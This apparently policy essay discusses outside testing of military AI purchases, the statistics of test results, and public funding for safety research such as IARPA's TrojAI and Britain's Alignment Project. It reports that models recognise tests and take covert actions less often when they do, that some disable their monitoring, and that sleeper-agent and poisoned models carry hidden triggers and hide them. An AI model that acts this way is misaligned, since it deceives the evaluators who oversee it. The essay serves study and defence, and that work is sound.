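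OpenAI widened its legal protection for researchers after reading a draft of the proposal, and Anthropic later began paying for reports of certain ways round its safeguards. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments require safe harbours if companies don't adopt them. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, has written standard terms for vendors in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. These terms bind only the company that adopts them and cover only systems it owns or controls. A researcher testing a product that combines Anthropic's model, Amazon's servers and Palantir's software might therefore need all three companies to adopt them.

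A government can instead write permission into the contract. GSA's draft clause does this for tests of the live system, but not for weights or trade secrets. The contract should also specify who is told about a flaw and when. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's policy is that researchers should not disclose a flaw to anyone else without notice from the company, which says it only wants to coordinate the timing. Delaying publication gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, but a commander who relies on the model needs to know immediately. The tester could therefore tell the buyer at once and the public after 90 days.

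Unless a contract gives outside testers a right to access, the vendor decides who gets in. OpenAI selects its own network of outside testers, and CyberScoop reports that some of them may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Government testers can lose access too. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

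Secrecy is another obstacle, because specialists in the internals of neural networks may lack security clearance, and cleared officers may not know how to examine a model. The specialists could study the weights at the vendor's offices while cleared testers try real missions in a classified facility. But both groups would miss a fault that shows up only when someone inspects the model's internals while it handles secret data, so the government needs at least a few people who can do both jobs. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the government's own testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it.

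### What a clean result proves

If a tester runs 300 representative trials and sees no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A system that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9 per cent, of passing all 300. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials without a failure, so it takes about 3,000 trials to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

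A failure rate just under 1 per cent may still be far too high. At that rate, a system that handles 10,000 requests a day would make almost 100 mistakes a day. If the tester sees one failure in the 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the tester would need 473 trials with no more than that one failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. For example, 300 satellite pictures might come from only ten passes over the same desert in clear weather. If the model's mistakes depend mostly on light and terrain, the tester has run something closer to ten trials than 300. Ten trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 26 per cent, and only for that desert in clear weather.

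Each result applies only to the version the tester examined. A tester can rerun the same secret questions after an update, but small changes are hard to detect. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the tester would need about 2,300 independent trials on each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The Federation of American Scientists notes that experts have not agreed how often to retest a model in use. A sensible minimum would be a quick test after every update and a fuller one when the vendor retrains the model or the military uses it for a more dangerous task.

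Suppose a hidden fault appears on one input in a million. A tester who runs 10,000 random trials has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and would need about three million trials for a 95 per cent chance. But if each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users made one random request a day, the fault would appear once or twice a day on average.

### When an enemy chooses the input

Random sampling doesn't represent an attack, because an enemy looks for the inputs that make the system fail. For example, a saboteur could alter the training data so that the model misidentifies vehicles whenever a request contains a certain sequence of four words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10 million billion possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion a day would need about 27,000 years to try them all, but the saboteur already knows which one works. A system that almost never failed in random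 testing could therefore fail nearly every time during an attack.

An enemy can exploit a system's faults without a saboteur. Its soldiers can paint their vehicles in different patterns, see which ones the system misses, and then use the best pattern on every vehicle. A fault that affected one picture in a million before the war might then affect most pictures.

A more useful measure of security is how much effort it takes to make the system fail. If three skilled teams attack it for a month and one succeeds on the second day, the buyer knows it is weak. If all three fail, the buyer has evidence that the system can resist those teams and their methods for a month, but a foreign intelligence service may have years. There is no formula for converting that evidence into a level of confidence, such as 95 per cent, that the system is secure.

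Deeper access partly makes up for testers' shortage of time. Charnock and colleagues report that testers who can manipulate a model's internals have found dangerous behaviour that questioning the model missed. Testers have much less time than the enemy, so giving them more access than the enemy is likely to have doesn't make a test unrealistic.

### When the model recognises the test

Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Security researchers have seen the same problem in malicious software that stays inactive in a test environment and acts only when it reaches a real target. A model can do this without having been sabotaged, because it may have learned in training to notice signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously easy opportunity to misbehave.

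Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, then edited its written reasoning to remove any thoughts about being in a test. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such thoughts instead, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment shows that recognising a test changed o3's behaviour, and that the 13.2 per cent figure alone would have understated the rate of covert actions in these tests by nearly half. Because these were tests for deception, the results don't show how often o3 deceives ordinary users.

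Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect whether it recognises a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for recognition the model put into words. Apollo Research warns that safety training can suppress a behaviour without removing what produces it, so screening can miss hidden behaviour.

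Clean trials prove less if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well when it can. Suppose a model recognises 270 of 300 tests and always behaves well in those. The tester has learned about its normal behaviour only from the other 30. If those are clean, they can rule out failure rates above about 10 per cent, whereas 300 unrecognised tests could rule out rates above about 1 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the tester learns nothing about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, however many trials are run.

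Apollo Research concludes that outside testers need access to a model's internal activity and to any tool the vendor uses to make the model less aware of being tested. Apollo sells tests for deception, so it would benefit from this advice, but the o3 experiment was impossible through an ordinary interface. The military can also make its tests harder for a model to recognise. It could give a new model the same real requests that current staff handle, and compare its answers with theirs without acting on the model's. The model would then have fewer clues that its answers would not be used.

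### Setting the pass mark in advance

Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) advises agencies to set acceptable failure rates before testing begins. Otherwise, an office that has already promised a system to a general may decide, after seeing the results, that a 4 per cent failure rate is good enough. Agencies would record the acceptable rates in the programme's test and evaluation master plan, which lays out its testing, and compare the results with them. Until the government issues new guidance, they could write the rates into the success criteria of prototype agreements.

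Apollo also recommends using the military's existing test stages. Developmental testers would first look for deceptive behaviour in a controlled setting, and check whether people could still contain the model if the testers had missed some. Operational testers would repeat the work in realistic conditions, starting with unclassified, low-stakes tasks and moving gradually to more serious ones. A model that showed any worrying behaviour would go back to developmental testing. This advice is practical because the offices and procedures are already in place, although the Pentagon's testing offices have lost many of their staff.

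A pass mark must also specify the number of trials. Suppose the Army will accept a failure rate of up to 1 per cent and demands 300 trials without a failure. A good model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing. If the Army instead ran 2,000 trials and allowed up to 12 failures, bad models would be no more likely to pass, but the good one's chance would rise to about 79 per cent. A vendor that has improved its model has more reason to accept the longer test, and the buyer is less likely to reject a system it needs.

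The acceptable failure rate should depend on the kind of mistake. A model may be useful even if it misreads 1 per cent of travel claims, but not if it deliberately disables its monitoring in 1 per cent of trials. The military should investigate any confirmed case of deliberate sabotage, however low the overall rate.

### Do outsiders know enough?

Vendors sometimes object that outsiders know too little about a model to test it well. A tester who doesn't know how to set up a model may report that it can't do something when it can. The vendor's engineers have also seen earlier versions fail and have the best tools for examining the model.

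But the military knows things the vendor doesn't. The Federation of American Scientists points out that outside suppliers are unlikely to reproduce the military's understanding of its missions, its classified information about threats, or the unusual cases its people encounter. For example, a logistics sergeant may know that soldiers routinely report fuel in the wrong units after a night march, an error the vendor's engineers are unlikely to include in a test.

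Outsiders have also found faults that insiders missed. CyberScoop notes that government researchers discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in models that OpenAI and Anthropic gave them. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that independent researchers found in released models, including some involving languages with little training text. These findings show that the vendors' own tests had gaps, though not what share of faults outsiders catch.

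The o3 experiment is a good example of what a vendor and an outside tester can do together. OpenAI could let the researchers edit its model's reasoning, and Apollo Research had expertise in deception. Apollo proposes that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the vendor's own testers have, unless the vendor can show that the outside testers don't need it. That is a reasonable default because the vendor has already built the tools.

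A joint arrangement can still leave the tester dependent on the vendor. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR would have learned more from seeing the results.

The vendor and the tester can cooperate without sharing every decision. During developmental testing, the vendor should explain how the model works, disclose the weaknesses it knows about and help fix faulty tests. For the acceptance test, the tester should choose the questions, keep them secret until the end and write the report. If the vendor thinks the tester has misunderstood the model, it can attach a reply to the report, and the buyer can pay to rerun the disputed trials with both sides watching.

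## Who should pay for safety research outside the vendor?

A test applies a known method to one system, such as checking a model for one suspicious phrase. Research creates methods that any buyer can use, such as a way to find such phrases without knowing them in advance. A system's buyer or vendor has an obvious reason to pay for a test, but research is harder to fund because everyone shares the benefit, so governments have paid for some of it themselves.

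### The search for hidden triggers

In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI to detect sabotaged AI models. Such a model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the saboteur chose. In an example from IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

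IARPA assumed that the buyer had the finished model, including its weights, but not the training data. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) excluded methods that relied on finding that data or on comparing the model with an untampered copy. It also asked researchers to publish their code for anyone to use.

NIST, the US standards agency, ran the contest. For each round it trained a set of models and planted triggers in about half of them. It published some of the models, with labels, for the research teams to practise on. The teams then submitted detection software, which NIST ran on hidden models using machines with no network connection, so nobody on a team could inspect those models or adjust the software to suit them. In the first round, teams had 1,000 models to practise on and NIST tested their software on another 100. NIST built 19,264 models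 over the whole programme.

The software estimated the probability, p, that each model contained a trigger. Its score was −log(p) if the model was sabotaged and −log(1 − p) if it was clean, so lower scores were better. For a sabotaged model, an estimate of 99 per cent scored 0.01, 50 per cent scored 0.69, and 1 per cent scored 4.6. The testers later added a second measure, the chance that the software would rate a random sabotaged model as more suspicious than a random clean one. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

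*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that two methods did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but worked much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach as the models grew.

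In a 2024 round, four teams scored a perfect 1 on a test set of 12 language models, in which every planted trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the same software on models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to guessing. This is a serious weakness, because a saboteur who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. It isn't inevitable, though, since most of the software in an earlier question-answering round lost little accuracy on weaker triggers.

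False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn mistaken shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can trigger a detector. This would be more troublesome for a buyer than one would expect from the contest scores. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of sabotaged models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half the models are sabotaged, as in the contest, 90 per cent of its alarms are correct, but if only one model in 1,000 is sabotaged, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are correct. At that rate, an alarm would justify investigating a model but would be weak grounds for rejecting it.

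Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, and his colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trigger with certainty without damaging the model, and that the older detection methods are impractical for today's largest language models. The programme therefore did not give the Pentagon a reliable scanner for frontier models, but it did produce a large public collection of sabotaged models and a much better understanding of which methods fail. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which had no part in the programme, used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. This is stronger evidence of the programme's value than the number of papers its teams published, which Reese put at more than 150 when he spoke to SIGNAL Media for *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

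### Attacks outside the laboratory

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has also worked on AI security. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception developed defences against manipulated inputs and public tools for testing those defences. Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where, as DARPA points out, researchers control the data and can see inside the model. A painted pattern that fools a camera in a laboratory may not fool one on a drone moving through dust.

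A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to find out which attacks work in the field. DARPA's *SABER* describes a plan to build a team of specialists to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. The work combines testing and research, because the specialists will examine particular machines using techniques and tools that don't yet exist.

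Even a defence agency can't assume it will have access to equipment. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a bidder asked whether to budget for commercial AI components. DARPA answered that the programme would supply some things, but "it wouldn't hurt" to set aside money for equipment.

### The Alignment Project

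Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems act as people intend. It began in 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By the end of its first round, it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. *The Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute) lists governments, charities and vendors among the funders. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total (Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026)).

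*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 applicants competed for the grants, so about one in 13 succeeded. Many of the roughly 740 rejected proposals were surely weak, but if even one in ten deserved support, the fund turned away more good projects than it paid for.

The grants are too recent to judge by their results. They are also less directly useful to a military buyer than TrojAI or SABER, because much of the work is basic research in fields such as mathematics and cognitive science. The institute expects to offer other academic grants but says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so a research team that needs five years to solve a problem can't rely on this programme for continued funding.

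### Institutes without a budget

Section 224 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 could provide longer support. It allows the defence secretary to create one or more National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institutes at universities that do Pentagon research or at senior military colleges. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025) provides for five-year awards that the secretary can renew once. The institutes could use the money to prepare test data, give researchers computing power and build facilities for evaluating AI before the military uses it.

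Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) suggests that they could also design benchmarks for national security and "honey pots", realistic situations that tempt a model to misbehave. This would be valuable because a university can't easily imitate a military network without the military's help.

But section 224 permits the secretary to create the institutes without requiring it, and it sets no funding amount. Senator John Cornyn's *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not mention money for them either. Cornyn, who sponsored the provision, emphasises training staff and bringing new technology into the forces, so an institute could follow his priorities and do very little safety research. WTAW's *Texas A&M Is In The Running For A Federal Military Institute* names one possible host.

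It is unclear whether any institute has received money under section 224. Congress could provide some in the defence appropriation for fiscal 2027, but it had not passed that bill by 3 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Since section 224 became law, the Pentagon has funded a university AI centre. Prairie View A&M University's *PVAMU awarded nearly $10 million to advance artificial intelligence for national defense* (2026) describes a five-year Army grant of $9.9 million for work on manufacturing, communications and cybersecurity. The announcement does not connect the grant to section 224, but the amount suggests that a modest institute might cost about $2 million a year.

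### What a levy would raise

A government could instead charge a small levy on its AI contracts and spend the money on research. The four defence agreements of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million. A 2 per cent levy on that would raise $16 million, or $8 million a year over two years. A year of the levy would equal about 22 per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate in Transformer's report. The year's money would cover 13 grants of average size, or four university centres like Prairie View's.

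The levy would raise much less if it applied to the money the Pentagon has actually committed. By March 2026 the Pentagon had committed about $2 million to OpenAI. A 2 per cent levy on that would raise $40,000, less than the Alignment Project's smallest grant. Raising $8 million a year would take $400 million of actual annual spending, roughly what GenAI.mil would cost if the Pentagon paid $20 a month per user.

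Taxpayers would probably pay part of a levy on vendors through higher prices. The levy would also require an act of Congress, because American agencies must normally hand the money they collect to the Treasury. It would be simpler for Congress to require the Pentagon to spend an amount equal to 2 per cent of its AI purchases on outside research. The research budget would still grow as the military bought more AI, but the money would not pass through the vendors first.

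Under either arrangement, research money would fall when a large contract ended, perhaps halfway through a project. The fund could guard against this by keeping a year's spending in reserve.

### Who chooses the research

Who pays matters less if the funders can't choose the projects or suppress the findings. The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit founded in Boston in 1980 to study air pollution, is a good model. For most of its history, the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have each paid about half of its core budget. A committee of scientists, not the sponsors, chooses and oversees the studies. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not they suit the sponsors.

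This arrangement proved useful in a dispute over two large American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to premature death. The environmental agency used the studies to justify stricter limits, and industry groups questioned the findings. The institute commissioned independent researchers to reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the results. Companies that burn fuel or make engines could not easily dismiss the confirmation as the work of a hostile regulator, because vehicle makers had helped fund the institute.

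An AI version of the Health Effects Institute would be harder to run. The institute can measure air pollution without a car company's permission, but researchers can't study the inside of a proprietary model unless its vendor lets them. Even a vendor with no say over the projects could stop one by refusing access, so the funding agreement would have to commit each vendor to providing models and computing power as well as money. There are also few frontier vendors, so losing one could greatly reduce the budget. If five vendors shared half the cost equally, each would provide a tenth of the total.

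| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government, from its annual budget | It can support secret work and long, unglamorous studies | Ministers or legislators can end it |
| Vendors, through a levy on contracts | The budget grows with government purchases | Income falls when contracts end |
| Government and industry jointly | Each side has reason to trust the results | A vendor may refuse access to its models |
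| Philanthropists | They can act quickly and support unpopular ideas | They can't provide classified data |
| A single vendor | It can supply its own models and engineers | It may avoid research that could hurt its sales |

The Alignment Project combines several of these. Its advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Kolter's knowledge of frontier models is useful, and his position isn't evidence that OpenAI influenced any grant. But a fund that pays for research into its sponsors' products should keep anyone with ties to a sponsor out of decisions about individual projects.

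Vendor grants are most useful when they come with access. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic gave the Alignment Project computing resources, which let academics run experiments they could not otherwise afford. Free computing probably costs a vendor less than its list price, and it may lead researchers to study that vendor's models instead of a rival's. A fund can still accept this help, but it should also pay for computing that researchers can use to study any model.

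### What public money can add

A public programme has no sales to lose by reporting that its methods don't work. A company selling software to detect sabotaged models would be reluctant to tell customers that the software works poorly on the models they use most. IARPA frankly described the failures of its TrojAI programme in the final report.

Public funding doesn't guarantee publication. When TrojAI was ending, SIGNAL Media reported that its final report "may or may not be publicly released". IARPA eventually released it, but agencies should decide whether results will be published before the research begins. Grants could require publication within six months, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Someone outside the programme should decide what falls under the exception, because an official who commissioned a project with disappointing results has a reason to withhold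 them.

The government also gains people who understand the technology. To run TrojAI, staff at NIST and several research centres had to sabotage thousands of models themselves. An official who has done this can ask a vendor much better questions about its training data than one who has only read about it. The agency loses this expertise if those staff leave or if it disbands the team at the end of the programme.

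### Vendors have the models

Critics of public research can fairly reply that companies hold most of what researchers need. TrojAI's teams, for example, could begin serious work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023. The largest models in the contest had 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and the leading commercial models are much bigger. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as weight analysis did.

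The objection is strongest for research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, or on safeguards that a vendor has to build in during training. It is much weaker for mathematics, for measuring how people use AI, and for methods that researchers can develop on models with public weights and later try on a vendor's model. Those trials would need a few weeks of access to the vendor's model, which is much easier to negotiate than access for the whole project.

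Governments can also buy computing power for outside researchers. The Pentagon has asked for $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 to modernise its AI supercomputers and expand secure computing, ExecutiveGov reports. If Congress agreed and the Pentagon reserved 1 per cent of that for safety research, it would provide $295 million, about eight times the Alignment Project's first round. Researchers would then have one less reason to depend on the vendor, though they would still need access to its proprietary model.

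Recruiting staff is harder, since vendors can pay far more. The British institute has nevertheless recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Interesting work and a public purpose can evidently attract some experts to government, though probably not enough to match the vendors in every field.

### Would vendors have paid anyway?

Public money produces no additional research if it pays for work that a vendor would have done anyway. Suppose a vendor expects an $8 million project to add $10 million to the value of its product. It would do the work without help, so a public grant would only save it $8 million. A project that cost more than it was worth to any one vendor would probably not happen without a grant. Governments should therefore prefer work that is useful to many companies but hard for any one of them to profit from, such as TrojAI's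 public collection of models.

The available evidence is only partly relevant. Belenzon and Cioaca found that government research contracts led companies to spend more of their own money on research. But those companies hoped to win large orders later, and a government grant to a university gives a vendor no such prospect. The vendor might even cut its own safety team because academics are now doing the work.

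Research on hidden triggers offers a little evidence against that fear. While TrojAI was under way, Anthropic published a study of "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, the study's main finding was that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour and sometimes taught the models to hide it. The public programme did not drive Anthropic out of the field, though nobody knows whether the company would have done more without it.

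Public money can also displace private research by hiring researchers away from vendors. An $8 million budget would pay for 16 researchers at $500,000 each, including computing costs. If all 16 came from vendors' safety teams, the government would gain independent research, but the total amount of research might not grow. Grants that train students avoid this problem, although a new doctoral student may need five years to become an expert.

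### Getting the results used

A buying office can ignore good research, particularly when the results are hard to apply. Most of TrojAI's methods require a model's weights. GSA's revised draft clause would not oblige contractors to disclose them, so a civilian agency buying under that clause could have a free detector that the government paid to develop, but no right to run it. A contract could solve this without disclosing the weights by letting an official watch the vendor run the detector on the vendor's own servers.

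Research software also goes out of date. TrojAI's teams had to do a lot of extra work to adapt their detectors from one kind of AI to another, and a procurement officer can't be expected to do the same. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he hoped someone would create an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, after the American organisation that tests electrical products for safety. The institutes in section 224 could do part of that job if the Pentagon funded them. With $1 million of an $8 million annual budget, an institute could employ several engineers to keep the best tools working on new models and help buying offices use them.

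SABER has a better chance of influencing purchases because it will examine machines that are close to deployment. If its specialists found that a cheap sticker made a drone lose its target, the officer buying the drone would know what to ask the vendor. Basic research rarely produces results that buyers can use so quickly, and a fund that demanded such results would pay only for tests. The Pentagon could still require each buying office to record which published methods it had tried on a high-risk system and why it had left out the others. That would take an official an afternoon, and researchers would learn which of their methods were too slow, too expensive or impossible to use under the contract.
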